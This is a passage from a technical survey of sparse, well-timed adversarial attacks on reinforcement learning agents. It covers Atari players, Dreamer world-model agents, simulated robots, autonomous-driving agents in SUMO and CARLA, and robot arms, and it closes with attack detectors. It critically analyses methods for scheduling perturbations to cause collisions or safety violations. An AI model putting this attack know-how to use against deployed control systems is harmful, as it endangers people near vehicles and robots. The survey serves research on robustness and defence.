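The score F puts an upper limit on the number of steps attacked. Neither the success rate nor the share of return lost can exceed 1, so the attack rate is at most 2 − 2F. Against DQN agents, with Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, F was 0.951 in Pong and 0.977 in Breakout, so the average attack rate was at most 9.8% and 4.6% respectively. In Ms. Pacman, F was 0.679, which allows any rate up to 64%.

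The same experiments also compare the preference gap with attacks spread uniformly over the episode, which Lin and colleagues' original test did not do. The preference gap had the higher F in 11 of the 15 combinations of game and perturbation method against DQN agents, but the uniform attacks had the higher F in 13 of 15 against A2C agents. A preference-gap rule therefore does not always beat a schedule that ignores the victim's outputs. Since F includes the success rate, one possible reason for the A2C result is that perturbations often failed at the steps where those agents were most confident.

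### What remains heuristic

The recursion is exact only if the adversary knows G, the advantages and which actions it can produce. A neural network trained on practice episodes estimates these, and the proof of optimality does not cover the network's errors. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* defines an attack as having an "optimal formulation" if every exact solution of its objective is an optimal adversary, which doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution. Lee and colleagues prove that their gradient method approaches a local minimum under assumptions about smoothness and noise, but concede that it is difficult to tell whether a particular agent meets them.

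Estimation errors are especially harmful to timing because the decision depends on a small difference between two large numbers. In the Seaquest example, a 1% error in the value of an average state would be almost four times the average difference in value between the best two actions. The worst action's value may differ more from the others, but the adversary also has to estimate the value of saving an attack for later, which depends on everything that could happen after that point.

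False alarms do more harm when the attack budget is small. Suppose that an adversary with one attack has a 0.1% chance at each step, independently, of mistaking a harmless step for the best opportunity. Over 1,250 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%, so the adversary would usually have used its attack before a critical moment near the end of the game. For an adversary with 50 attacks, losing one or two would make little difference.

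The remaining budget is the simplest part of the recursion to carry over to a neural network, because the network can take it as one more input, as in *Sharpening the Spear*.

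## 2025 and 2026: short windows and regular intervals against simulated robots

The recursion for a limited number of attacks lets the adversary use them at any time steps, however far apart. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) object that this is often unrealistic, because the adversary must be able to alter the victim's observations at arbitrary moments. They also object that attacks designed to do severe damage in short bursts often take far too long to compute. The critical point attack, for example, needs about 1,000 network evaluations per time step in TORCS.

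### A single window of attacked steps

Krish and Rahmati's attack, SequΛ, uses ideas from earlier attacks on critical moments but perturbs observations only during a small number of consecutive steps.

This leaves far fewer schedules to choose from. A 1,250-step episode has 1,241 possible windows of ten steps, compared with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ ways to place ten attacks freely. The adversary makes only one timing decision, which is when to start. For any attack of this kind, the general recursion then splits into two simpler parts. Let F_t(s, k) be the largest expected loss from attacking k steps in a row, starting in state s at step t:

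$$F_t(s,k) = \max_{\tilde a}\left\{-A(s,\tilde a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_{t+1}(s',k-1)\mid \tilde a\right]\right\}, \qquad F_t(s,0)=0$$

With a window of K steps and a victim whose normal action is a, the best the adversary can do from step t is

$$W_t(s) = \max\left\{F_t(s,K),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[W_{t+1}(s')\mid a\right]\right\}$$

It should start as soon as the first term is at least as large as the second.

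Krish and Rahmati tested SequΛ on simulated MuJoCo robots with continuous observations and actions. They report that attacks in brief windows can drastically reduce performance and are as effective as non-consecutive attacks. They also found cases where attacking at isolated key moments did not do enough damage.

In principle, limiting an adversary to consecutive steps can never help it. An unrestricted adversary could also choose any window of K steps, so its best schedule does at least as much damage as the best window. If a window does as much damage as a non-consecutive attack, either the most damaging steps are next to each other or the adversary chose the non-consecutive steps badly. The failures at isolated moments are therefore evidence against the rules used to choose those moments.

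Consecutive steps probably matter more for a robot than for a Pong paddle because a robot has inertia. After one wrong action, the agent receives a true observation and can correct the error before the robot has moved far. If the wrong force continues, the error grows quickly, because distance under constant acceleration grows with the square of time. A body moves 100 times as far in ten steps as in one. Ten separate pushes, each corrected before the next, may never make the robot fall. The invented example of two adjacent mistakes, harmless separately but harmful together, works the same way.

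A window of consecutive attacks can't improve on Sun and colleagues' result in Hopper, where they needed to attack only one step. They needed five in HalfCheetah, so whether the attacks are consecutive or scattered could matter more there.

The window is also less realistic if the attacker chooses when it starts, because choosing requires monitoring the robot beforehand, much as a threshold rule does. For an attacker who happens to be near a robot for two seconds, the relevant figure would be the average damage from a window at a random time, which could be much lower than the damage from a well-chosen one.

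### Every n-th frame, against agents with a memory

In one *ARB4WM* schedule, the adversary perturbs every n-th frame, so it does not need to judge when to attack. Kos and Song did the same with every tenth frame of Pong, but the agents attacked in *ARB4WM* have a memory.

The victims are Dreamer and three of its variants: R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. Each learns a model of its environment from images and improves its policy using trajectories imagined with that model. The agent's internal state has two parts, with one representing what the agent is uncertain about and the other carrying information from earlier steps. At each step, the agent updates this state using its last action and the current image, then chooses an action based on the new state.

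A perturbation can therefore affect actions long after the altered image has gone. For small perturbations, *ARB4WM* approximates the total change in the network's output at step t as

$$\text{change}_t \;\approx\; \sum_{k=0}^{t} H_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\,E_k\,\delta_k$$

From right to left, E converts the perturbation δ at step k into a change in the encoded image, and B converts that into an error in the internal state. Each A determines how much of the error survives one more step, and H converts what remains into a change in the output. For the current image, where k = t, there are no A's. If the A's shrink errors, the effect of an old perturbation soon fades. Otherwise it lasts, and later perturbations can add to it.

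As a simplified model of a periodic attack, suppose the memory is a single number. Each perturbation adds an error of 1, always in the same direction, and half of any error survives each step. If the adversary perturbs every frame, the error builds up to 2. If it perturbs every fourth frame, the error peaks at about 1.07 and falls to 0.13 before the next perturbation, averaging 0.5. A quarter of the perturbations therefore produces a quarter of the continuous attack's error. In this linear model, the average error is proportional to the attack rate, however slowly the memory fades.

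The actual tests used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems that run in MuJoCo. The adversary had full access to the victim's network and used five kinds of perturbation. They were designed to:

- change the agent's action probabilities
- make its actions more random
- lower its value estimate
- push its internal state away from the correct one
- make that state disagree with the model's prediction

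The adversary computed each kind both with FGSM and with a ten-step version of the same idea.

The benchmark's score is roughly the average return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12, divided by the maximum return of 1,000. It includes size 0, which means no attack and makes up a sixth of the weight. Even an attack that left no return at any other tested size would therefore score about 0.16 against an agent that normally scores 0.96. The following figures are averages over the five kinds of perturbation, and lower scores mean more damage:

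| Frames perturbed | Attack rate | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 100% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame, random noise only | 17% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

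The other two agents followed the same pattern. Under the attack that makes the internal state disagree with the model, Dreamer scored 0.585 with every frame perturbed, 0.803 with every second frame, 0.950 with every fourth and 0.963 with every sixth. Dreamer-Pro scored 0.505, 0.757, 0.926 and 0.946 at the same intervals.

The random noise in the last row did so little harm to the agents that its scores are a reasonable estimate of their normal scores. Compared with those scores, perturbing every second frame caused about half the loss of the continuous attack. Perturbing every fourth frame caused only about 6% of that loss for R2-Dreamer and 11% for Dreamer-InfoNCE. Under the linear model, the figure would be 25% if return fell in proportion to the error, so the agents evidently tolerate small or brief errors. *ARB4WM* attributes the recovery to clean images, which partly correct the internal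 state when enough of them arrive between attacks. Clean images also give the agent time to correct the robot's movement, which would help even an agent without a memory.

### How much of the damage comes from memory?

Perturbing the first half of the episode did more damage than perturbing the second half, which *ARB4WM* takes as evidence that early errors stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. A simpler explanation is that in many control tasks the robot first has to get into position, for example by swinging a pole upright or moving an arm to a target. An early attack delays this, and the robot may still be far from where it should be when the attack ends. In the second half it may only have to hold its position. An agent with no memory could therefore show the same difference, but all four victims have memory, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Restoring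 the agent's correct internal state halfway through, while leaving the robot where it is, would show how much of the later loss comes from memory.

The results for the five kinds of perturbation give the memory explanation little support either. If lasting errors in memory caused most of the damage, the perturbation designed to push the internal state away from the correct one should lose the least effectiveness when used rarely. Applied at every fourth frame, it left R2-Dreamer with a score of 0.953 and Dreamer-InfoNCE with 0.917. The perturbation designed to lower the value estimate did more damage, with scores of 0.890 and 0.886. This isn't decisive, because a large error in the internal state isn't necessarily harmful. An attack optimized to cause the memory error with the worst consequences over the next few steps might do more damage when used rarely, but none of the five is designed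 this way.

### STAR chooses variables within an observation

An adversary can also try to make each perturbation more effective without changing when it attacks. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) do this with STAR, a method that selects which parts of an observation to alter and requires white-box access. They work with robots whose observations are lists of numbers, such as joint angles.

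They illustrate the idea with a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the state variables, the robot strayed a little and sometimes came close to a hazard but still reached the goal. When they concentrated a perturbation of the same total size on the direction in front of the robot, it hit hazards and never reached the goal. They call the first attack a "uniform attack", meaning uniform across state variables rather than time steps.

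Whether it helps to concentrate a perturbation on a few variables depends on how its size is measured. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often limit the perturbation's Euclidean length in tasks like this one. Under a limit of ε, an adversary who alters n variables equally can change each by ε/√n. If a robot has 64 readings and 4 of them face forwards, spreading the perturbation across all 64 changes each by ε/8, while concentrating it on the forward 4 changes each of those by ε/2, four times as much. If each variable had its own limit, as in most of the Atari attacks, leaving the other 60 readings alone would not allow a larger change to those 4.

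In the demonstration, the researchers chose the forward direction themselves. STAR uses a learned soft mask to reduce the perturbation on variables that matter little. Earlier methods weighted variables by the gradient of the victim's policy, which measures how strongly each one affects the next action. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure because the agent may take a different action and still collect about the same return. The preference gap has a similar weakness as a way to choose time steps.

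STAR is also designed to increase the mutual information between the perturbations, the states and the victim's actions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is high when the adversary uses varied perturbations and each has a predictable effect on the victim's actions and the states it reaches. Increasing it is meant to spread the victim over a wider range of states and lead it into ones where it is vulnerable. This makes some sense because a trained agent normally keeps to situations it handles well.

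Zhang and colleagues report that STAR outperformed the best existing attacks, but their adversary draws a new perturbation at every time step, and only the size of the perturbation is limited. The results therefore don't show how few steps STAR would need to attack. A more damaging perturbation could reduce that number, but measuring the reduction would require a test that limits the number of attacked steps.

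### The Advantage-based Temporal Attack links perturbations over time

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* introduces AAT (Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer), which coordinates successive perturbations by computing each one from the recent history of states, perturbations and actions. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning usually compute each perturbation from the current state alone.

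The network processes this history in several windows of increasing length. Within each window, an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each past step, and the result is a vector o. The network then combines the vectors from all K windows:

$$z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \odot o^{(k)}$$

Each g is a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each window's vector to use. The short windows are meant to help the adversary change the victim's next action, and the long ones to keep the perturbations pushing towards the same outcome.

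AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks, which can be as crude as random noise or FGSM. It scores each recording by adding up a transformed version of the victim's rewards:

$$\hat R = \sum_t \log_{1/2} r_t, \qquad 0 < r_t \le 1$$

The attack's score rises as the victim's reward falls. A step on which the victim earns 1 adds nothing to the score, a reward of 0.5 adds 1, and a reward of 0.25 adds 2.

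Most recordings of crude attacks contain few good perturbations. To learn from these recordings anyway, AAT estimates how much better each perturbation was for the adversary than the usual one in the same state. This is the standard reinforcement learning advantage, applied to the adversary's perturbations instead of the victim's actions. The network can then learn from a single effective perturbation in an otherwise poor recording and reuse it in similar states.

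Once trained, AAT produces a perturbation in a single pass through the network. This partly addresses Krish and Rahmati's complaint that attacks are slow, although the adversary must first collect the recordings and train several networks. An adversary with black-box access trains its own agent as a substitute for the victim and collects data from that agent.

In tests on Atari games, the DeepMind Control Suite and a football simulator, AAT matched or beat the main existing attacks. It beat the existing attack trained on rewards by about 3%. AAT is much more complicated, and such a small gain may not be worth the extra training.

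AAT limits the Euclidean size of each perturbation but not the number of attacked steps. Its windows are stretches of history that the network takes as input, whereas SequΛ's window contains the steps the adversary attacks. The two ideas could still be combined. Coordinating perturbations should help most when they are close together, because with widely spaced attacks the robot may use the clean observations in between to recover from one perturbation before the next.

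### Comparing the schedules

The three kinds of schedule require different access. For consecutive and periodic attacks, most of the published evidence comes from simulated robots:

| Schedule | Access needed for the timing | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Able to alter any observation, usually after monitoring the victim at every step | About 25% of steps matched the uniform attack in Atari games (Lin and colleagues); one to five steps significantly reduced reward in MuJoCo (Sun and colleagues) |
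| Consecutive | One unbroken period, plus monitoring beforehand if the adversary chooses when to start | As effective as non-consecutive attacks in MuJoCo (Krish and Rahmati); the first half of an episode caused about 56% and 62% of the continuous attack's loss for two agents (*ARB4WM*) |
| Periodic | Repeated access throughout the episode, but no monitoring between attacks | Every second frame caused about half of the continuous attack's loss, and every fourth frame 6% and 11%, for the same two agents (*ARB4WM*) |

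A periodic attack is the easiest to schedule because the adversary only has to count frames. If the adversary computes a new perturbation for each attacked step, it also needs the current observation at that step. The attack requires access throughout the episode, so an adversary with only one brief opportunity could not use it.

At an attack rate of 25%, Lin and colleagues matched the uniform attack in Atari games, while perturbing every fourth frame hardly affected the Dreamer agents. Good timing may explain only part of this gap, because the agents, tasks and perturbations also differed.

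The comparison between halves of an episode and alternate frames in *ARB4WM* is much cleaner because it uses the same agents, kinds of perturbation and attack rate. Attacking the first half did slightly more damage than attacking every second frame, and attacking the second half did less, so when the attacked half came mattered at least as much as whether the attacked frames were consecutive. But half an episode is a very long window, so the result may not apply to the short ones that Krish and Rahmati have in mind. Their comparison covers short windows and non-consecutive attacks, but not regular intervals. Kos and Song compared a value threshold with regular intervals on a single Pong agent.

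None of these experiments includes all three schedules. *ARB4WM* would be a good place to add the missing one, because it already uses the same agents and perturbations across schedules. The timing method by Qiaoben and colleagues would suit its continuous actions. That method could select a quarter of the frames to attack. Comparing the result with attacks on every fourth frame and on a single block with the same number of frames would show how much choosing the moments adds to the attack's effect.

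## 2025 and 2026: adversaries with a fixed number of attacks against driving agents

Success is easier to define for an attack on a simulated car, which either hits something or doesn't, than for an attack on a simulated robot, where researchers have to decide how large a loss of return counts. Driving is also a good test of timing because a collision may come several steps after the wrong action that caused it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared, the limits in several of these experiments, needs about two seconds and 15 metres to stop. The adversary in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which has no limit on attacked steps, therefore tries to cause unsafe actions over several steps. Sun and colleagues needed only one wrong steering command in TORCS, but an adversary can cause a collision in traffic only if another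 car is in the way.

### About three attacks per left turn

In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the SUMO traffic simulator to model a car turning left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights. They argue that most of the dangerous moments occur in the few seconds when the car crosses the junction. Each episode lasts at most 30 steps. The agent controls only the car's acceleration. It observes the car's speed and direction, and the position and movement of the six nearest vehicles.

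As in the antagonist attack, a second agent, the adversary, learns when to attack and which action to induce, in this case an acceleration. Fan's team trained it with PPO and changed its reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The victim earns up to 1 per step for speed and loses 1 for a collision, so an adversary rewarded with the negative of the victim's reward could do well just by slowing the car down.

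They also added two numbers to the adversary's observation: how many attacks remain and the action the victim would take without an attack. During training, they ended each episode once the adversary had used all its attacks, so that it would not learn from long stretches in which it could not attack.

The following collision rates are for FGSM perturbations, with the average number of attacked steps in brackets:

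| Victim | No attack | Attack at every step | Limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

TD3 is a successor to DDPG, and FNI-RL is designed for safe driving. Fan's team say that about three attacks make up roughly 10% of an episode, but a collision ends the episode early. The PPO agent's average return under the limited attack suggests its episodes lasted about 18 steps, which puts the attack rate nearer 14%.

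They also report that the limited attack is at least 130% more efficient than attacking at every step. Their efficiency score multiplies the collision rate by e^(−0.05N), where N is the average number of attacks. An attack that always causes a collision but takes 17 steps scores 0.43, the same as one that causes a collision half the time in three steps. The reported gain therefore depends heavily on how much the formula penalises each attack.

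The comparison with constant attacks shows that most of the perturbations were unnecessary, but not how well the adversary chose when to attack, because Fan's team did not test the same kind of learned attack at random steps. Their random attack perturbed nearly every step with randomly chosen accelerations, yet it caused collisions in only 46% of the PPO agent's episodes, so the choice of acceleration mattered.

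The limited FGSM attack caused collisions less often in light traffic (64% to 82% of episodes, depending on the victim) than in heavy traffic (88% to 96%).

### Using earlier attacks to train a new adversary

In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues built directly on this attack. They kept the binary attack variable, the fixed budget, the two extra inputs and the collision reward, but rewarded the adversary only for collisions that its attacks caused. Their main addition was an "expert" that helps the adversary early in training, when it has few attacks to experiment with.

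The expert imitates adversaries trained by the earlier method. Fan's team recorded those adversaries in several scenarios, kept only successful episodes and discarded some of the steps without attacks so that they would not dominate the data. The expert consists of five networks, each containing three smaller networks and a router that sets their weights for the current situation.

The new adversary learns by PPO, with an extra term that penalises it for differing from the expert:

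$$\text{objective} = \text{PPO objective} - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi^{adv} \,\|\, \pi^{e}\right)$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's action probabilities are from the expert's. A constant β would hold the adversary back once it became better than the expert, so Fan's team reduce β as its results improve:

$$\beta = \eta\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (R^* - R_i)\right)^{k}$$

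R* is the best possible return, R_i is the return in a recent episode, K is the number of episodes averaged, and η and k are constants. Since a collision earns 1, the average gap is the share of recent episodes in which the adversary failed. If k is 1, β falls to 0.4η when the adversary succeeds in 60% of those episodes.

A weakness of this rule is that it measures how far the adversary is from perfect success, not whether the adversary is better than the expert. If the expert's advice is bad, the adversary keeps failing, β stays high, and the adversary keeps following the advice.

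The main tests used a budget of four attacks and changed each input by at most 0.05. The victims were PPO, SAC and TD3 agents, which either turned left at the junction or merged from a slip road onto a main road. Without an attack they crashed in at most 2% of episodes. The baselines were an adversary with no expert and two that also used the expert: one subtracted the divergence from the adversary's reward, and the other limited how large the divergence could be. The table gives collision rates, with the average number of attacks in brackets:

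| Victim and task | No expert | Reward penalty | Divergence limit | Decreasing β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 54.7% (2.9) | 53.5% (3.3) | 61.5% (3.2) | 63.7% (3.1) |
| PPO, merging | 82.5% (2.8) | 76.2% (2.6) | 70.3% (2.4) | 82.5% (2.7) |
| SAC, left turn | 72.3% (2.8) | 78.5% (2.7) | 76.8% (2.7) | 81.2% (2.7) |
| SAC, merging | 69.8% (2.8) | 68.2% (2.6) | 69.8% (2.8) | 70.3% (3.0) |
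| TD3, left turn | 39.2% (3.3) | 79.8% (2.8) | 78.2% (3.0) | 80.5% (2.9) |
| TD3, merging | 65.5% (2.5) | 59.7% (1.6) | 54.2% (3.5) | 56.0% (3.1) |

The average collision rate rises from 64.0% without the expert to 72.4% with the full method, but most of this gain comes from the TD3 agent's left turn. Without that case, the averages are 69.0% and 70.7%. In the left-turn case, the unguided adversary's collision rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs, compared with less than 1 for the full method. The expert seems to be most useful for preventing failed training runs. The other two guided methods did almost as well in this case, so the decreasing β contributed little to the gain.

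Guidance did not help in merging, except for a negligible gain against SAC. The expert was poor at this task. Used alone against the PPO agent with the same limits, it caused collisions in 16% of merging episodes, compared with 51% of left turns. Against the TD3 agent in merging, all three guided methods did worse than the unguided one, and the full method also needed more attacks.

### What the adversary gains by knowing its remaining budget

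An adversary that sees its remaining budget can make different decisions in the same state, as the recursion does and a fixed threshold cannot.

Suppose that an attack now would cause a collision with probability 0.3, and that the only later opportunity would do so with probability 0.6. If the chances are independent, these are the overall chances of a collision:

| Attacks left | Attack now | Wait |
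|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 72% | 60% |

The adversary should wait if it has one attack left, but if it has two, it should attack now and, if the car survives, again later. Attacking whenever the probability exceeds 0.2 uses a single attack too early. Raising the threshold to 0.5 fixes this but leaves one of two attacks unused.

The remaining budget is an even more important input because of how Fan's team trained their adversaries. The episode ends when the last attack is used, so two identical traffic situations can have different outcomes depending on how many attacks remain. An adversary that doesn't receive the budget as input can't distinguish them.

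How much the input helps in practice is unknown. Both papers by Fan's team mention ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, but neither gives results for an adversary without this input. Neither compares its adversary with a fixed threshold.

*Less is More* shows that a larger budget hardly changed how many attacks the adversary used. Against FNI-RL, adversaries trained with budgets of 5 to 10 averaged 2.6 to 3.6 attacks. The collision rate was 86% with a budget of 5 and 94% with a budget of 10. Fan's team explain that a perturbation sometimes fails to produce the intended action, and spare attacks let the adversary try again.

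### The Split Temporal Adversary chooses a sensor

The Split Temporal Adversary (*STA*; Xiong and Chang, 2026) replaces a sensor's current reading with an old one instead of adding a small perturbation. The victims drive in the CARLA simulator. Each receives a front camera image and a list of numbers containing the car's speed and planned route, and controls the steering and throttle. When the adversary attacks, it chooses either the image or the numbers and substitutes the reading from ten steps earlier, so the agent receives two real readings from different moments.

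The adversary observes the current sensor data, the victim's intended action and its own remaining budget. One output determines whether to attack, and the other determines which sensor to delay. Training adjusts the sensor output only at steps when the adversary attacks, because the choice of sensor has no effect at other steps. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for an adversary that chooses an acceleration.

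A collision counts as a success if it happens within a fixed number of steps after an attack, so the training episode continues for that many steps after the attack budget runs out. In the pseudocode of both papers by Fan's team, the episode ends as soon as the budget runs out, so an adversary whose last attack causes a collision two steps later gets no reward for it. Extending the episode fixes this, but it can also reward the adversary for a collision that would have happened anyway.

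Which sensor to delay depends on how strongly it affects the victim's action and how much its reading has changed. Xiong and Chang approximate the change in the action as

$$\|\Delta a\| \approx \left\|J_m\left(z^{(m)}_{t-k} - z^{(m)}_t\right)\right\|$$

Here z is the victim's internal representation of sensor m, k is the delay, and J describes how sensitive the action is to that representation. If a car approaches an obstacle at constant speed, its speed reading from ten steps ago is still correct, but the image from ten steps ago shows the obstacle further away than it is now. If the car has just braked hard, the old speed reading is badly wrong. Xiong and Chang suggest that numerical readings often have more influence because they directly affect control, but they don't report how often the adversary chose each sensor.

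In their tests, the adversary could attack 30 steps in an episode of at most 50. The comparison attacks delayed one or both sensors at random steps, or used PGD, a repeated version of FGSM, at moments chosen by a learned adversary. DARRL is a driving agent trained to withstand perturbations, and the last victim uses a vision-language model (VLM), which processes both images and text. The table gives collision rates, with the average number of attacks in brackets:

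| Victim | No attack | Random, one sensor | Random, both sensors | PGD | Split Temporal Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% (29.5) | 12.0% (28.9) | 16.8% (29.4) | 35.6% (24.2) |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% (29.8) | 5.2% (29.7) | 16.8% (29.5) | 18.2% (25.6) |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% (29.8) | 6.8% (29.5) | 32.2% (28.9) | 18.6% (26.1) |
| VLM-based | 2% | 0% (30.0) | 2% (29.9) | 2% (30.0) | 62% (27.0) |

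This is not a sparse attack, because an average of 24 attacks covers almost half the time steps in even the longest possible episode. The adversaries in SUMO needed about three, but the counts are not directly comparable, since delaying a camera image is very different from making a small change to every input.

Xiong and Chang emphasise that their adversary used 17.8% fewer attacks than PGD against the PPO agent. This may be because it caused more collisions rather than because it used attacks sparingly, since a collision ends the episode and leaves the rest of the budget unused. If the adversary used all 30 attacks in every episode without a collision and about 14 in those with one, the average would still be 24 per episode.

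The advantage over PGD is only 1.4 percentage points against SAC. If the reported variances refer to rates between 0 and 1, the standard deviations across training runs are about 3 and 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. PGD was clearly better against DARRL.

The result for the VLM-based agent is the best evidence that timing matters, because the adversary delayed only images and so could not benefit from choosing between sensors. Delaying images at random steps caused almost no collisions, even with slightly more attacks. For the other victims, the adversary chose both the moment and the sensor, and Xiong and Chang did not test either choice separately. They also did not test the adversary without its remaining budget or the victim's intended action as inputs.

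### Counting attacked frames on robot arms

Most attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, perturb every frame. One test in *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The attacked models, ACT and Baku, are robot-arm policies that learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. An attack succeeds if it makes the robot break a safety rule, such as by moving a knife too close to a person.

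A trained network predicts how strongly, and in which direction, the robot's movement needs to change. The adversary attacks often while the required strength is above a threshold, usually early in the task, and skips more frames later. In one scenario with Baku, attacking every 3.05 frames on average had a 100% success rate, the same as attacking every frame.

Attacks at fixed intervals of two or three frames succeeded less often than attacks timed by the adaptive schedule. The three-frame interval has almost the same attack rate as the adaptive schedule, so this comparison isolates the effect of timing much better than most. But it covers one scenario with 20 test sequences, and attacking a third of the frames is still a high rate.

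### Access, training and other victims

*Less is More* describes its attack as black-box because the adversary sees only the victim's observations and actions. However, FGSM and PGD need gradients, and the paper doesn't describe a substitute network that could supply them. *Sharpening the Spear* explicitly uses the victim's policy to compute perturbations. The Split Temporal Adversary needs no gradients, but it has to know what the victim would do before deciding whether to change the input. In practice it would need control over the sensor data and either its own copy of the policy or a way to query the victim's policy twice at each step.

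Training also requires a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Fan's team trained each adversary in *Sharpening the Spear* for 512,000 steps (at least 17,000 episodes), after training the victim for only 14,000 steps. Xiong and Chang trained their adversary for 800,000 steps, nearly twice as many as their PPO victim. The expert also requires training the earlier adversaries whose attacks it imitates.

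The driving results come from one junction, one merging task and one CARLA town in clear weather. In SUMO, the other cars follow simple rules, but real drivers might brake or swerve to avoid a car that behaves strangely. Chang co-wrote all four papers that report budget-limited attacks on driving agents, so the results need independent confirmation.

Similar attacks worked on several kinds of agent, with varying success. With a budget of five attacks and perturbations of at most 0.03, Wei and colleagues caused collisions in 82% of episodes for a PPO agent and 32% for an SAC agent trained with a safety constraint. The PPO agent never crashed without an attack, so its safe driving in normal conditions did not show that it could resist one.

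Attacking several victims is different from reusing one adversary against a new victim. The expert had low success in merging, while an adversary trained from scratch caused collisions in 82.5% of the same PPO agent's episodes, which suggests that an adversary may need new training for each task. Huang and colleagues' attack on ACT also had a lower success rate when they computed perturbations on a substitute, at 10% compared with 50% when they had access to the real policy.

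## Whether fewer attacked steps are harder to detect and defend against

Lin's team and Sun's team both argued that an adversary who attacks fewer steps is harder to notice, but neither ran a detector. Later work repeats the argument as if it had been tested. In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022) write that Sun's team damaged the agent severely "while being undetectable". Whether attacking fewer steps makes an adversary harder to detect depends on what the detector measures.

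### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

Lin and two others from the preference-gap team also worked on detection in 2017. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from the previous frames and the agent's actions. The agent's policy then processes both the frame it received, x, and the predicted frame, x̂. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

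$$D_t = \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid \hat x_t) - \pi(a \mid x_t)\right|$$

If D exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the step and the agent acts on the predicted frame instead. A perturbation computed to fool the policy should have little effect on the prediction network, so the prediction should stay plausible even if the adversary also perturbed some earlier frames.

The victims were DQN agents playing Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pacman. The adversary attacked each step with a probability of 0.5, using one of three perturbation methods and changing each pixel by at most 0.003. The researchers measured precision (the share of flagged steps that the adversary had attacked) and recall (the share of attacked steps that the detector flagged). They counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action. Their detector generally did better than three others designed for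 single images.

They did not report precision and recall at lower attack rates, and precision depends heavily on the rate. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked steps and 1% of clean ones. If the adversary attacks half the steps, 99% of the flags are correct. If it attacks three steps in a 1,250-step game, only 18% are correct. The detection rate is the same in both cases, but the second has far more clean steps per attacked step, so most of the flags are false alarms.

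They did vary the attack rate from 0 to 100% when they measured the return. Agents that acted on predicted frames kept playing well even when the adversary attacked a large share of the steps. Agents that instead took random actions at the flagged steps did much worse.

The formula for D doesn't depend on how many other steps the adversary attacks. A sparse attack may help this detector, because the prediction network then works mostly from clean frames. The preference-gap rule may also help it. If the predicted frame is accurate and a perturbation swaps the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions, D is exactly twice the preference gap. For example, with action probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gap is 0.58 and D is 1.16. An adversary who waits for a large gap therefore chooses the steps where this detector should get its strongest signal. The experiment used randomly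 chosen steps, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

The method depends on accurate predictions. In Pong, more accurate prediction networks were better at detecting attacks. The researchers expect difficulties outside simulators and controlled settings such as indoor robotics.

### Looking for unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and colleagues built a detector, AD³ (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), that uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. A trained agent tends to follow certain patterns of actions. For instance, after moving up, it may usually move up again. AD³ uses 12 clean episodes to estimate the probability of each action given the previous one, and another 24 to set a threshold. During a new episode, it estimates the same probabilities from the actions so far and calculates their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learned ones. It raises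 an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by enough during a set window of steps.

The estimate is unreliable at the start of an episode, when there are few actions to count. In Pong, AD³ therefore ignores the first 400 steps and uses a window of 200.

Tekgul's team tested it on DQN, A2C and PPO agents against five attacks that perturbed observations by up to 0.01 per pixel throughout the episode. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect in all 15 combinations of agent and attack. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 combinations, and recall in the other three was between 0.5 and 0.8. Detection was harder in Breakout because an attacked game could end after only 112 steps. Against the DQN agent in Breakout, precision was 0.7 for four of the attacks and 0.2 for the fifth.

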